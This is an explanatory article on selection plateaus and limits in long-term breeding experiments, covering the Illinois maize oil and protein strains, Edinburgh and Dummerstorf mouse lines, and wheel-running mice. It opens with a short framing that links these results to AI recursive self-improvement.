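# Selection plateaus in breeding experiments as evidence on limits to sustained optimization

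## How do breeders select, and what counts as a plateau?

Artificial selection means breeding from the plants or animals that come closest to what a breeder wants, then doing the same with their offspring. Farmers have done it since domestication. Geneticists also do it experimentally, selecting on one trait, such as the weight of a mouse or the oil in a maize kernel, for as many generations as time and money allow. The Illinois maize experiment has run for more than a century. The records of these experiments help show whether a process that keeps choosing the best of what it has and building on it goes on improving or stalls.

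The question now has practical importance for AI. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses the term only when the process needs no human intervention. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a small version of this process with an agent that rewrote its own code, tested the rewritten versions and kept the best as the starting point for the next rewrite. This appears similar to what breeders do, but how similar it is depends on how breeding works.

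### Running a selection experiment

The experimenter measures the trait in each individual of a generation, breeds from the best, and repeats the process with their offspring. In *Limits to Behavioral Evolution*, Careau, Wolak and colleagues (2013) analysed a modern example, the selection of house mice for how far they chose to run. Each young adult had access to a wheel for six days, and its score was the average number of revolutions on days five and six. In each of four selected lines, the experimenters measured roughly a hundred mice a generation and bred from the best runners within each family. After 15 to 20 generations, these mice ran about two and a half to three times as far per day as unselected mice.

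The experimenters bred four control lines alongside the selected ones, without regard to running. Careau and colleagues measured the response to selection as the difference between a selected line's average and the average of the four controls. The raw averages rose and fell from one generation to the next, probably with the seasons, and subtracting the control average removes most of that variation.

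Without controls, a rising average is hard to interpret. A flock that gains weight over twenty years may have better genes, better feed, fewer infections or some mixture of these. Hill (2008), in *Estimation, effectiveness and opportunities of long term genetic improvement*, accepts a plain comparison across generations only where the environment is constant. A laboratory can come close to that when measuring bristle number in fruit flies, but this is much harder for litter size in mice because health problems arise even in well-run colonies.

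An unselected control flock lets researchers measure how much breeding has changed broiler chickens. In 1957 researchers crossed four broiler strains to create such a flock, which has been bred without selection ever since. Havenstein and colleagues later raised birds from this flock alongside a commercial strain from 2001, and gave each kind either a modern feed or one mixed to 1957 specifications. Hill reproduces the males' weights at 42 days:

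| | 1957 feed | 2001 feed |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 birds | 591 g | 641 g |
| 2001 birds | 2,271 g | 2,903 g |

The new feed added 50 g to the old birds and 632 g to the new ones. On either feed, the new birds weighed roughly four times as much as the old. Hill estimates that genetics accounts for about 80% of the improvement. No single figure can be exact, because part of the gain required both the new genes and the new feed.

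Unselected control populations can change genetically too. In a small flock, chance alone changes which genes pass to the next generation, so a control has to be large, and a large flock of uncompetitive birds is expensive to keep. Natural selection may also lower a control's performance, particularly if its founders were the best stock of their day. Breeders have argued at length over whether selected animals had improved or their controls had declined. Plant breeders can mostly avoid the problem by storing seed and growing old and new generations in the same field.

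### What parents pass on

A gene can exist in several versions. A mouse or a chicken carries two copies of nearly every gene, one from each parent, and passes one of the two at random to each offspring. Traits such as body weight depend on many genes, most with a small effect, and on food, health and luck.

LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection* simulates selection on such a trait. Before selection, the average individual carries 100 gene copies that increase the trait. The selected parents carry 108 on average, and so do their offspring. This raises the frequency of these copies only from 50% to 54%, so nearly all the variation remains for the next round of selection.

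Not every genetic advantage passes to the offspring. Some depend on having a particular pair of versions of one gene, and a parent passes on only one of the two. Others depend on combinations across different genes (epistasis), which reproduction breaks up. A parent's breeding value is the part it transmits predictably. The additive genetic variance, V_A, is the variance of breeding values in the population, the part of the variation that selection can use. Heritability, h², is V_A as a share of all the variation in the trait, from genes and environment together. It is specific to a population and its surroundings. Rearing the same animals in more uniform conditions raises h² without changing any genes.

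The number of parents also matters, because a small group loses gene versions by chance. Once one version has replaced all the others, which geneticists call fixation, selection has no variation to act on at that gene. Geneticists usually measure exposure to this loss by the effective population size, N, the size of an idealized population that would lose variation by chance at the same rate as the real one. N is often well below the actual population size. If the number of parents varies between generations, N follows the harmonic mean, which gives the smallest generations the most weight. For example, successive generations of 30, 30 and 6 parents average 22 but give an N of about 13. Roberts (1966), in *The limits to artificial selection for body weight in the mouse I*, calculated N in this way for seven selected lines of mice and got values between 14.5 and 19.5.

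### The breeder's equation

Suppose the chosen parents exceed the population average by an amount S, the selection differential. The breeder's equation predicts the response R, the change in the average from their generation to the next:

R = h²S

Offspring usually fall short of outstanding parents because a measurement is an imperfect guide to breeding value. An animal that measures 20 units above average probably has good genes and probably also had some luck. If h² is 0.4, the best estimate of its breeding value is 0.4 × 20, or 8 units above average. Its offspring inherit the genes but not the luck. Averaging over all the chosen parents gives the breeder's equation. The derivation in *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a textbook chapter, also requires that offspring values increase linearly with parental values and that the average would not change without selection. In practice these conditions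 hold roughly, and they hold best over the first few generations.

S depends on how variable the trait is, so breeders often write it as S = iσ. Here σ is the phenotypic standard deviation, a measure of how much the trait varies among individuals, and i is the selection intensity, the number of standard deviations by which the parents' average exceeds the population's. For a trait with a bell-shaped distribution, the fraction kept as parents determines i, which is 1.27 for the best 25% and 2.06 for the best 5%.

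A breeder might select on a trait with an average of 100, a standard deviation (σ) of 10 and a heritability (h²) of 0.4. Keeping the best 20% gives a selection intensity (i) of 1.4.

- The parents exceed the average by S = 1.4 × 10 = 14, so they average 114.
- The response is R = 0.4 × 14 = 5.6, so their offspring average 105.6.

A breeder who kept only the best 5% would get about 8.2. That is less than 50% more, from a quarter as many parents, and having so few parents makes the line lose variation faster.

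Breeders can also use the equation backwards, dividing an observed R by S to get the realized heritability. In one early round of selection on maize oil, according to LibreTexts, the parents were 0.42 percentage points above the average and their offspring 0.32, which gives a realized heritability of 0.76. That figure would also include the effect of any difference between the two growing seasons, which the calculation can't separate out.

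Anyone who breeds for a living cares about gain per year, and for this there is a second form of the equation:

gain per year = iρσ_A / L

The new terms are σ_A, the square root of V_A; the accuracy ρ, the correlation between the score used for selection and the true genetic merit; and the generation interval L, the average age of parents when their offspring are born. *The Breeder's Equation and Selection Response*, a course text, gives this form, and BREEDPLAN, a genetic evaluation service for beef cattle, gives it to working breeders. It agrees with the first form in the example, where V_A is 40 and σ_A is therefore about 6.3. If breeders select only on an animal's own measurement, ρ is the square root of h², about 0.63. The product 1.4 × 0.63 × 6.3 is again 5.6 per generation, or 2.8 a year if L is two years.

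The second form shows that more accurate selection can slow progress. If the breeder waited to judge each candidate by the performance of its offspring, ρ might rise to 0.9, which would raise the gain per generation to about 8. But if waiting lengthened L to five years, the gain per year would drop to 1.6.

If h² and S stayed constant, the total response over n generations would be n × h²S. In the example, ten generations would move the average by 56 units, or more than five standard deviations, which is further than almost any individual in the starting population. But h² and S may not stay constant. Selection changes the frequencies of the gene versions it acts on, and over many generations the effect on V_A becomes extremely hard to predict.

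### Slower response, plateau and limit

The response to selection can weaken considerably without stopping. Suppose V_A in the example falls by half, from 40 to 20, while the rest of the variance stays at 60. Heritability drops to 0.25 and σ to about 8.9, so keeping the best 20% yields 3.1 units a generation instead of 5.6. Roberts expects any long selection programme to approach a ceiling in ever smaller steps.

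A plateau is a period in which the population average stops changing although selection continues. A selection limit is a value that continued selection cannot move the population beyond under stated conditions. A plateau can be seen in the data, but claiming a limit means predicting what further selection would do, which requires evidence of a cause. Writers on breeding use these terms inconsistently. Roberts uses "limit" for the plateaus in his mice, whatever their cause. Groen Kennisnet's *Selection limits*, from an animal-breeding textbook, reserves the word for a plateau that no change of environment can end.

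The stated conditions matter because a limit usually applies to one line. In his theory of selection limits, Robertson (1960) distinguished the total advance a line has made by the time its genes are fixed from the possible advance it would have made if every desirable gene version in the starting population had been fixed. A small line can stop well short of the possible advance because it loses some desirable versions by chance. Its limit is therefore weak evidence of what a larger line from the same founders would have reached.

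Even a plateau is hard to recognise. In Roberts's work, the average weight of twenty to fifty large mice had a standard error of half to three quarters of a gram. A line gaining a tenth of a gram a generation would look flat for at least five generations before it moved by that much. Roberts conceded that he had placed the limits of his lines by eye, and thought it impossible to date them exactly. Careau and colleagues used a formal test. They plotted each selected line's accumulated response against its accumulated selection differential, and compared the fit of a straight line with that of a line that bends and goes flat. Three of the four selected lines had clearly levelled off at around generation 20, and the fourth did so later and less certainly.

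The researchers also checked that selection was continuing. If the best runners had left fewer pups than the other parents, selection would have been weaker than the records suggested. Weighting each parent by its number of offspring corrects for this, but the correction did not explain the plateau in these mice.

### Finding out what has stopped a line

Breeders have four main tests for a plateau, and the most direct is to reverse the selection. If a line that has stopped rising falls readily when the breeder selects downwards, it still has additive variance, so something other than a lack of variance caused the plateau. If the line does not move, that variance has probably run out. A response to reversal does not prove that the line could have risen further, because the remaining variation may be of little use in that direction.

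The breeder can also stop selecting and take parents at random. If the average then moves back toward its earlier level, that suggests natural selection had been opposing the breeder's selection. A stable average is weaker evidence that variation has run out, since a population can hold plenty of variation that no selection is acting on.

Roberts (1966), in *The limits to artificial selection for body weight in the mouse II*, tested a line of large mice and a line of small ones with relaxed and reversed selection. The large line responded to neither, and Roberts concluded that its additive variance was effectively exhausted. Body weight in the small line rose slightly under relaxed selection and readily under reversed selection, so not all of its genes had been fixed. The most likely obstacle to further reduction was that the smallest mice tended to die before anyone could select them.

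Breeders can cross lines that have reached a plateau to test whether they stopped responding to selection because they lacked different useful gene variants. Roberts (1967), in *The limits to artificial selection for body weight in the mouse III*, crossed four large lines, each at its own limit, and selected for another eighteen generations. The crossed line reached 40 g, while the original line he kept for comparison had a limit of 32 g. Each of the four had evidently lacked some useful gene variants that another still carried. He also crossed three small lines, but fifteen generations of selection produced hardly any change, so crossing does not always restore the response to selection.

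The fourth test is to change the environment. Groen Kennisnet describes a line of quail selected for weight at four weeks of age, in which the response levelled off at about generation 25. The response resumed when the birds were given better feed. They had the genes for further growth but had lacked the nutrients for it.

These tests can show why a line stopped responding to selection, but they are less good at proving that the plateau is permanent. Roberts's large line, which did not respond to reversed or relaxed selection, became sharply heavier after twenty generations at its apparent limit. He thought the most likely explanation was a rare new combination of genes already in the line.

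## How far have long selection experiments moved a trait?

Some selected lines have ended up far outside the range of the population they came from. The best-documented case is a maize experiment at the University of Illinois, where C. G. Hopkins began selecting for kernel oil and protein content in 1896. *Maize selection passes the century mark* (2004) describes it as the longest continuous genetics experiment in higher plants. The experiment also had a practical purpose. In *Ten Generations of Corn Breeding* (1908), Smith wrote that people were coming to see the value of maize bred for special uses as well as for higher yields.

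### The Illinois maize experiment

Hopkins started from a single variety, Burr's White, whose plants pollinated one another freely and so differed genetically. He founded four strains from it and selected them for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein. Every year the experimenters analysed individual ears and grew the next generation from the best. According to *From Means to QTL* (Dudley, 2007), they kept about one ear in five for most of the experiment and 12 out of 60 in later years. By 2005 they had completed 106 generations of selection for high oil and 105 for high protein.

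Burr's White contained about 47 g of oil and 109 g of protein per kilogram of kernel. After 100 generations the high-oil strain contained 224 g/kg of oil, a gain of about 177 g/kg. After 99 generations the high-protein strain contained 269 g/kg of protein. The low-oil strain could lose only about 47 g/kg, and it fell to almost no oil. The low-protein strain stopped at around 50 g/kg of protein, which Hill thinks is probably near the minimum for a viable seed. Neither low strain fell any further after generation 76.

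For much of the experiment's history, the researchers measured progress by comparing the high and low strains in the same year, which reduces the effect of good and bad seasons. Dudley gives these differences:

| Generation | Oil, high minus low (g/kg) | Protein, high minus low (g/kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.5 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 47.1 | 56.2 |
| 28 | 83.5 | 82.2 |
| 50 | 143.5 | 145.4 |
| 61 | 140.6 | 197.5 |

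The comparison doesn't remove all the variation between seasons, as the slight fall in the oil difference between generations 50 and 61 illustrates.

By generation 61, the difference between the strains was 34 times the original population's "phenotypic standard error" for oil and 19 times for protein. A standard error normally means the uncertainty of an average, but here it must mean the phenotypic standard deviation (σ). Dividing the 140.6 g/kg difference in oil by 34 gives about 4 g/kg, a plausible standard deviation for ears that average 47 g/kg. If 4 g/kg were the standard error of an average over fifty ears, the standard deviation among single ears would be about seven times as large, and some ears would need to have a negative oil content.

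On this scale, the high-oil strain alone was about 43 standard deviations above Burr's White by generation 100. In a bell-shaped distribution, only about one individual in a billion is more than six standard deviations above the average, so nobody could have found such an ear by searching the original variety, however large the field. The averages of the selected strains were also outside the range of any unselected maize.

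The best check on the yearly records is to grow several generations side by side. Researchers first did this for generations 65 to 70, since they had no seed from earlier ones, and found significant progress in every strain. Later trials of 33 generations, up to about the hundredth, confirmed that the high-oil and high-protein strains were still responding to selection, so changes in the weather or in laboratory methods can't account for the later gains. The yearly measurements are the only evidence for the first 65 generations, and they can vary a good deal. Dudley's figures for the high-protein strain at around generation 70 range from 228 to 266 g/kg, depending on the set of measurements.

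**Reversed selection.** After 48 generations, the experimenters began selecting part of each strain in the opposite direction to test for remaining variation. The reversed high-oil strain and both reversed protein strains appeared to respond within two generations. The reversed low-oil strain hardly changed at first, but later trials showed it gaining oil. After seven generations of selecting the reversed high-oil strain for less oil, the experimenters began selecting part of it for more oil again. This "switchback" strain was still gaining oil in the trials that followed generation 100 of the main experiment. Hill takes the responses to reversed selection as evidence that the strains still had a lot of variation after 48 generations.

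Direct estimates of genetic variance support this. At generation 65, all four strains had significant genetic variance for the trait under selection. Researchers used these estimates to predict that one more round of selection would move each strain about as far as the average round had so far. The prediction was correct for the high strains, but the low strains soon stopped changing. Between generations 69 and 98, the genetic variance in the high-oil and high-protein strains did not change significantly.

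The high-protein strain began to respond faster after generation 53, when the experimenters started adding nitrogen fertilizer. Its gain rose from 1.4 to 2.6 g/kg per generation, and its realized heritability from 0.07 to 0.12. Plants need nitrogen to make protein, but a direct effect of the fertilizer would have raised protein content once rather than increasing the gain in each generation. Dudley attributes the faster response to plants with gene versions for very high protein, which could now express them, so the experimenters could select them. The faster rate apparently didn't last. In side-by-side trials, protein rose from 228 g/kg at generation 67 to 269 g/kg at generation 99, or about 1.3 g/kg per generation.

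The strains' extreme composition did not necessarily make them better maize. Oil and protein content are shares of the kernel, so an increase in one has to displace something else, which in these strains was mostly starch. Between generations 65 and 100, the high-oil strain gained 63 g/kg of oil and lost 99 g/kg of starch. Over a similar period, the high-protein strain gained 41 g/kg of protein and lost 93 g/kg of starch.

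The experimenters achieved this with few parents, usually about 30 plants a generation according to Hill. From the numbers of parents, researchers calculated inbreeding coefficients above 0.8 in every strain by generation 70, meaning that chance alone should have removed more than 80% of the starting variation. An idealized population loses a fraction 1/(2N) of its variation each generation, so this corresponds to an effective population size (N) of about 22 or less. The high strains still kept responding to selection for at least another thirty generations. Proposed explanations include a large stock of rare favourable gene versions in Burr's White and new mutations.

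### Mice and chickens

The Illinois experiment had only one strain for each trait and direction, so its results could partly reflect luck or a peculiarity of maize. Long experiments on animals make that less likely. The longest on mice began in 1969 at Dummerstorf in Germany, where researchers crossed four inbred and four outbred strains to make one varied founder population. *Genomic characterization of the world's longest selection experiment in mouse* (Palma-Vera, Reyer and colleagues, 2022) describes five lines selected from that population, two for litter size and one each for body mass, protein mass and running endurance. Each line had 60 to 100 breeding pairs a generation, and an unselected control line from the same founders had 125 to 200.

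Selection for body mass at six weeks of age began in 1975. For most of the experiment, the breeders ranked litters by the weights of two randomly chosen males from each (Jahnel, Langhammer and Reinsch, 2026, *A random regression model for total litter weight in mice*). This selection was mild, since the breeders took parents from between 45% and 90% of the litters, while the Illinois experimenters kept about 20% of the ears.

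After 100 generations, with an N of about 60, the mouse line was still responding to selection, although Hill saw signs that the response was beginning to slow. *Dietary intervention improves health metrics and life expectancy* (Müller-Eigner, Sanz-Moreno and colleagues, 2022) reports that males at generation 180 averaged 90 g at six weeks, compared with 35 g for controls. As adults they exceeded 110 g, while controls weighed about 45 g.

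The ratio of selected to control weight depends on the age at weighing. *Lifelong Obesity in a Polygenic Mouse Model* (Renne, Langhammer and colleagues, 2013) reported that at generation 146, selected males weighed 2.1 times as much as controls at three weeks and 2.7 times as much at twelve weeks. At generation 180, the ratio at six weeks was 2.6. Because these ratios are similar and were measured at different ages, they don't show whether the line gained much between the two studies. Renne and colleagues recorded some animals of more than 135 g and thought this was about as large as a mouse could grow.

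The two fertility lines changed just as clearly. For 162 generations, the breeders ranked litters of the second line by an index of litter size and weight. *Dampened HPG axis activity and altered ovarian gene transcription* (2026) gives the index as 1.6 times the number of pups plus the litter's weight in grams. The breeders included weight because selecting on number alone might have produced large litters of small, weak pups. They later selected on estimated breeding values for litter size instead.

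In litters born between 2011 and 2022, Jahnel and colleagues counted an average of 21.7 pups in one fertility line and 21.0 in the other, against 11.6 in the control line. The largest of nearly 5,000 control litters had 22 pups, about the average for the selected lines. The average pup weighed about 1.8 g in all three lines. The two fertility lines reached these litter sizes in different ways. Females of both release more eggs than controls, but only one line has follicles containing several eggs, and only the other has raised levels of the hormone progesterone.

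The selected Dummerstorf lines have lost much of their genetic variation. Around 2010 the institute moved the mice to a new building by transferring embryos, which created a population bottleneck. One fertility line restarted from only 19 pairs. When Palma-Vera and colleagues sequenced the mice, between 57.5% and 81.5% of the variable sites they examined had become fixed in the selected lines, while more than three quarters still varied in the control line. Some useful variation remains. Jahnel and colleagues estimated the heritability of total litter weight at 0.14 and 0.12 in the fertility lines, compared with 0.32 in the controls, though litter weight wasn't quite the trait the breeders were selecting by then.

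A separate experiment on litter size in mice ran for 122 generations. The average rose from about 10 live pups to about 20, while an unselected control population still averaged about 10 at the end. Hill reports that the line was still responding somewhat in its last 20 generations, and he calls the doubling neither spectacular nor trivial. The experimenters brought in selected animals from other lines, so part of the gain may have come from variation that the founders lacked. The Dummerstorf fertility lines came close to the same result without adding outside animals, though they took longer.

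Paul Siegel and colleagues in Virginia selected chickens for high and low body weight from a single population, which they founded in 1957 by crossing seven partly inbred lines of White Plymouth Rocks. Once a year they bred from the birds that were heaviest at eight weeks of age in one line and lightest in the other, with some restrictions to limit inbreeding. After 37 generations, birds of the high line weighed eight times as much as those of the low line. *Dynamics of Adaptive Alleles in Divergently Selected Body Weight Lines of Chickens* (Pettersson, Johansson and colleagues, 2013) reports a twelvefold difference after 53 generations.

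The twelvefold difference in weight between the two lines of chickens combines an increase in one line with a decrease in the other, so it overstates how much heavier selection made the high line. For example, the ratio would be twelve if the high line had tripled in weight and the low line had fallen to a quarter of its starting weight. The low line reached a plateau after about 25 generations while the high line was still responding, so most of the later widening probably came from the high line.

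### Commercial breeding

Laboratory experiments may understate what breeding can do. Hill points out that commercial breeders can select more intensely than these experimenters did, and usually from larger populations. Most of the experimental lines were also closed to new stock. The controls described earlier are needed to separate commercial breeders' genetic gains from the effects of better feed and care.

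Broilers have the best controls, and their weight showed a roughly fourfold gain between 1957 and 2001. Two trials compared commercial birds with the same unselected 1957 flock. In the first, a 1991 commercial strain weighed 3.11 kg and the 1957 birds 0.79 kg. In the second, a 2001 strain weighed 3.95 kg and the 1957 birds 0.81 kg. The commercial birds' advantage therefore grew by about 68 g a year up to 1991 and about 82 g a year over the following decade. The 1991 and 2001 birds came from different breeding companies, so the second rate may partly reflect a difference between companies. Over the whole period, the share of breast meat rose from about 11% to 21%.

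Comparisons of older and newer flocks suggest that breeders of laying hens worried about limits too soon. They were worried in the 1950s, partly because gains in the breeding flocks were not showing up on farms. Researchers later compared a commercial flock from 1993 with unselected lines that breeders had set aside in 1950, 1958 and the early 1970s. The 1950 line produced 34 g of egg a day, the 1958 line 37 g, the early 1970s line 41 g and the 1993 flock 49 g. Egg production had grown at least as fast after the early 1970s as before.

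In dairy cattle, geneticists have mostly had to use statistics to separate genetic from environmental causes of improvement. A bull's daughters may be milked in many years and herds, alongside the daughters of older and younger bulls. These overlaps let a statistical model estimate breeding values and environmental effects together, although the results depend on the model's assumptions about heritability and past selection. Hill (2010), in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, shows the results for American Holsteins, which averaged 5,859 kg of milk a year in 1957. Yield roughly doubled over the next half-century, and genetics accounts for about half of the increase. Genetic gain accelerated until the 1990s and has probably slowed since, partly because breeders began giving more weight to fertility and health.

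Maize allows a more direct comparison. Researchers used stored seed to grow hybrids released in different years, in trials in the American Midwest over three seasons. Yield rose almost linearly with year of release, by more than 1% of the average yield per year. Average yields differed greatly between seasons, but newer hybrids outyielded older ones by similar amounts in each.

These comparisons end in the 1990s or early 2000s, but more recent work examines whether breeders still have variation to select. *Genetic Variance Estimation over Time in Broiler Breeding Programmes* (2023) reports that genetic variance in a broiler population had risen slightly over time, although inbreeding would normally reduce it. Inbreeding in that population was increasing by less than 1% a year. Hill had earlier collected similar evidence. Growth had an estimated heritability of 25% and 32% in two modern broiler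 lines, compared with a traditional figure of 25%. The estimated heritability of milk yield rose from about 25% in the 1950s to 35% or more. Better records and more uniform conditions may explain part of the increase, but there is little sign that these populations are running out of variation.

In 2026, researchers at the University of Illinois's College of ACES studied the genetic variance of maize hybrids from two major breeding groups and urged breeders to bring in new sources of diversity.

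### Absolute and proportional gains

Whether a strain is slowing down depends on how one measures its progress. The Illinois high-oil strain gained 2.2 g/kg of oil per generation in its first nine generations and 1.6 g/kg per generation between generations 59 and 100. The early figure has a standard error of 0.7, so the two rates may not differ. Plotted against time, the strain's oil content rises in nearly a straight line for a century.

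A steady absolute gain becomes a smaller percentage gain as the average rises. The early gain was nearly 5% of the average per generation, because the strain then contained only 47 g/kg of oil. By generation 100, the gain had fallen to about 0.7%. At the early rate, the strain would have doubled its oil content in about 21 generations. Doubling it from the generation-100 level would take another 140 generations at the later rate, and the strain would then be nearly half oil.

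Broilers show a similar pattern over a shorter period. Their weight rose by slightly more grams per year in the 1990s than before, but the compound annual rate of increase fell from about 4% to 2.4%.

Realized heritability in the high-oil strain fell from 0.50 in the first nine generations to 0.08 in generations 59 to 88, a much sharper drop than in the absolute gain. In the breeder's equation, R = h²S, the gain (R) depends on how far the selected ears exceed the average (S) and the share of that advantage their offspring inherit (h²). A gain of 2.2 g/kg with a heritability of 0.50 implies that the selected ears exceeded the average by about 4.4 g/kg, while a gain of 1.6 with a heritability of 0.08 implies an excess of about 20. The experimenters were still keeping roughly the best fifth, so the ears must have become much more variable. In the first 28 generations, the standard deviation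 among ears had already risen in the high strains, though by less than the average did.

Progress can also be measured in units of the current phenotypic standard deviation. Since S = iσ, the gain per generation in these units is ih². With the best fifth kept as parents, i is 1.4, and the high-oil strain's gain fell from 0.7 standard deviations to about 0.11, less than a sixth of its original rate. Its gain in grams fell by only about a quarter.

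If h² and S stay constant, the breeder's equation predicts the same absolute gain each generation. As the trait increases, that gain becomes a smaller percentage of it, so a falling percentage isn't by itself evidence that a line is approaching a limit. Percentages are still useful for comparing traits with different units. The table converts each total change into an average compound rate, which hides any slowing during the experiment.

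| Population | Span | Start or control | Selected | Ratio | Average compound gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois high oil | 100 generations | 47 g/kg | 224 g/kg | 4.8 | 1.6% per generation |
| Illinois high protein | 99 generations | 109 g/kg | 269 g/kg | 2.5 | 0.9% per generation |
| Dummerstorf body mass, six weeks | 180 generations | 35 g | 90 g | 2.6 | 0.5% per generation |
| Mouse litter size | 122 generations | 10 pups | 20 pups | 2.0 | 0.6% per generation |
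| Broiler males, 42 days, 2001 feed | 44 years | 641 g | 2,903 g | 4.5 | 3.5% per year |

The Dummerstorf mice look slow partly because the table shows gains per generation. They go through nearly four generations a year, so 0.5% per generation is about 2% a year. The high-oil maize, with one generation a year, gained 1.6% a year. Broilers still improved faster than either, as expected from more intense selection in larger populations.

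## Where has the response stopped, and was it a true limit?

The Illinois high strains and the Dummerstorf mice were still responding after a hundred generations, but many selected lines stop after about twenty. Seven lines of mice at Edinburgh did so, four of them selected for large size and three for small. Roberts reviewed them in 1966, by which time breeders had selected each line for between 31 and 52 generations. Two of the seven began with stock that other breeders had already selected, so he measured the total response only in the other five:

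| Line | Direction | Weight at the limit | Generations to reach it | Total response in phenotypic standard deviations (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NF | up | 28 g | 22 | 3.4 |
| CFL | up | 29 g | 11 | 2.0 |
| CRL | up | 32 g | 17 | 3.3 |
| NS | down | 11 g | 26 | 5.6 |
| CFS | down | 14 g | 17 | 4.5 |

The response lasted roughly 10 to 30 generations across all seven lines. The total change was two to six σ, which is small compared with about 43 σ in the high-oil maize. It was also small by the standards of the time. Roberts quotes an expected gap of 10 to 20 σ between lines selected up and down from the same founders, but the gaps here were between 6.5 and 9 σ.

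Some of these lines declined during their plateaus. The average weight of RCL, one of the large lines, reached about 36 g and then fell by 16 g in five generations, although selection for large size continued. The line never regained its earlier weight. An unidentified disease was the best guess, because an earlier investigator had ruled out an accidental cross with smaller mice and found no sign that natural selection was working against large ones. The CFL line also declined, and ended not far above its starting weight.

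### How firm were the mouse limits?

The Edinburgh line that stopped at 32 g is the best candidate for a true limit. It responded to neither relaxed nor reversed selection, and heavier fathers did not have heavier offspring. Yet Roberts (1967), in *The limits to artificial selection for body weight in the mouse IV*, got past 32 g by mating fifteen females from this line to males from an unselected strain that averaged 22 g. After about sixteen generations of selection, the descendants averaged around 36 g. The lighter strain therefore carried gene variants for large size that the selected line lacked.

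Roberts also tried irradiating the testes of fifteen males to create new mutations. Their descendants settled about a gram above the old limit, but he couldn't say whether the radiation was responsible. Crossing four large lines had raised the average to 40 g, and when Roberts later reviewed his work in *Studies in Quantitative Inheritance and Their Implications for Animal Breeding*, he called crossing lines selected in the same direction the most successful method he had tried. The limit of 32 g was real for that line, but it reflected the genes the line happened to have rather than the most a mouse can weigh.

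Neither the four-line cross nor the cross with unselected mice made clear progress for about six generations. Roberts suspected that useful gene versions from different lines lay close together on the same chromosome, so that offspring would inherit one or the other until the chromosomes exchanged segments at a point between the two genes. He tested this with mice from the same four-line cross that had bred at random for seven generations, which would have allowed time for such exchanges. These mice responded to selection immediately, and within eight generations they had caught up with the line he had selected from the start.

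The cross of three small lines did much worse. After 24 generations of selection, its average weight still hadn't returned to the 10 and 11 g that two of its parent lines had reached, although their genes were certainly present in the cross. Fertility and survival were good, so natural selection was an unlikely cause. Roberts thought gene linkage was part of the explanation but doubted that it was all of it. Anyone who saw only this line would have put the lower limit on mouse weight well above what its own ancestors had reached.

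The Dummerstorf line selected for body mass went much further, to 90 g. Its effective population size (N) was about 60, against fewer than 20 in the Edinburgh lines, so it would have lost useful gene versions more slowly. But even unselected Dummerstorf males weighed 35 g, more than the average of most of the Edinburgh lines selected for large size, so population size was not the only difference. A limit in grams from one laboratory is therefore weak evidence of the limit for mice with other founders and living conditions.

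### The wheel-running mice

The most thoroughly studied plateau is in the mice selected for running. The experiment began in 1993 with 224 mice from a genetically varied laboratory strain. After two generations of random mating, the experimenters founded eight lines of ten pairs each and randomly picked four to select for running. Because they bred from the best male and female in every family, N was about 35 in each line, roughly twice that of the Edinburgh mice.

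When selection began, female mice ran about 5,200 wheel revolutions a day and males about 4,100, or 5.8 and 4.6 km. By the time the response stopped, females in the selected lines were running about 8,200 more revolutions a day than control females, and males about 6,400 more than control males. Careau and colleagues put the start of the plateau at generations 17, 18, 21 and 25 in the four lines. The height of the plateau also differed, from about 6,400 revolutions above the controls in one line to 8,400 in another. Because the lines had the same founders and the same treatment, these differences are hard to reconcile with a single fixed ceiling for all mice.

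The researchers could rule out the usual explanations for the plateau. Additive genetic variance (V_A) had not run out. It was lower in the selected lines than in the controls, but pedigree-based heritability estimates for both groups, before and after the plateau, were between 0.13 and 0.24. Realized heritability, meanwhile, had fallen from about 0.20 to 0.04, barely distinguishable from zero. Selection had weakened somewhat but was still substantial. Litters had not become smaller, and there was no sign that genes for running reduced litter size.

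Over the first ten generations, the genes that made a mouse run more also tended to make her a mother whose pups ran less, which would slow the response to selection. By the time of the plateau, this association had weakened so much that it might have been due to chance. In 2013, therefore, nobody could explain why the mice were not responding to selection even though they had heritable variation.

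Hiramatsu, Careau and Garland (2024), in *Can a Hybrid Line Break a Selection Limit on Behavioral Evolution*, tried to restart the response by crossing two lines. Crossing had worked in an earlier experiment, in which other researchers selected mice for building large or small nests. Those lines also stopped responding at around generation 20. The researchers crossed replicate lines at generation 46 to produce four hybrid lines, and all four passed the old limits within about ten generations.

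Hiramatsu and colleagues crossed two of the running lines after 68 generations of selection, then selected the hybrids and both parent lines for nine more. The first hybrids ran further than the average of the parent lines, as often happens when inbred lines are crossed. This advantage shrank, and from the sixth generation onward hybrid males ran no further than males of the parent lines. The females' advantage was also mostly gone by then, so crossing the lines had not overcome the limit.

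By then the heritability of running distance was close to zero, at 0.02 and 0.00 in the parent lines and 0.06 in the hybrids. The lines evidently still had usable variation when they stopped responding, then lost most of it over the next 45 generations. A plateau may therefore persist for a different reason than the one that started it, and tests done long afterwards may not reveal the original cause.

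Distance is the product of average speed and time spent running, and the hybrids still had heritable variation in running time. But the genetic correlation between speed and time was about −0.6. Gene variants that made mice run faster tended to make them run for less time, so selecting for distance changed neither much. In the founding population, the estimated correlation had been positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Hiramatsu and colleagues think this trade-off may explain why the limit persisted.

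Whether the trade-off is permanent depends on its cause. If the same genes raise speed and reduce running time, crossing lines won't remove it. If the cause is different genes that sit close together on a chromosome, they will separate over enough generations of breeding. The nest-building researchers let their hybrids mate at random for three generations before resuming selection. This step was skipped in the running experiment, which was short of space. Roberts's crosses needed about six generations to start responding. Nine generations in a single hybrid line may have been too few.

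Genes can keep changing a good deal after a trait's average levels off. *Large changes in detected selection signatures after a selection limit in mice* (Hillis, Yadgary and colleagues, 2024) compared DNA from the selected and control lines at generation 22, around the start of the plateau, and at generation 61. It found 258 regions of the genome where the selected lines differed consistently from the controls at generation 22, but only 11 at generation 61, when the strongest differences were mostly in new places. The earlier samples were less precise, so better measurement can't explain the larger number.

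Selection had not simply fixed the useful versions by generation 22 either. In the 13 regions with the strongest evidence, only about 9% of the variable sites had become fixed in the selected lines, about the same as in the controls.

Hillis and colleagues suggest that a physical constraint might produce both the plateau and the genetic turnover. Suppose sore joints stop a mouse after a certain distance, and any five of ten gene versions are enough to get it that far. Once most mice have five, a sixth brings no advantage. Selection no longer favours one set over another, so chance can replace some versions with others while the average distance stays the same.

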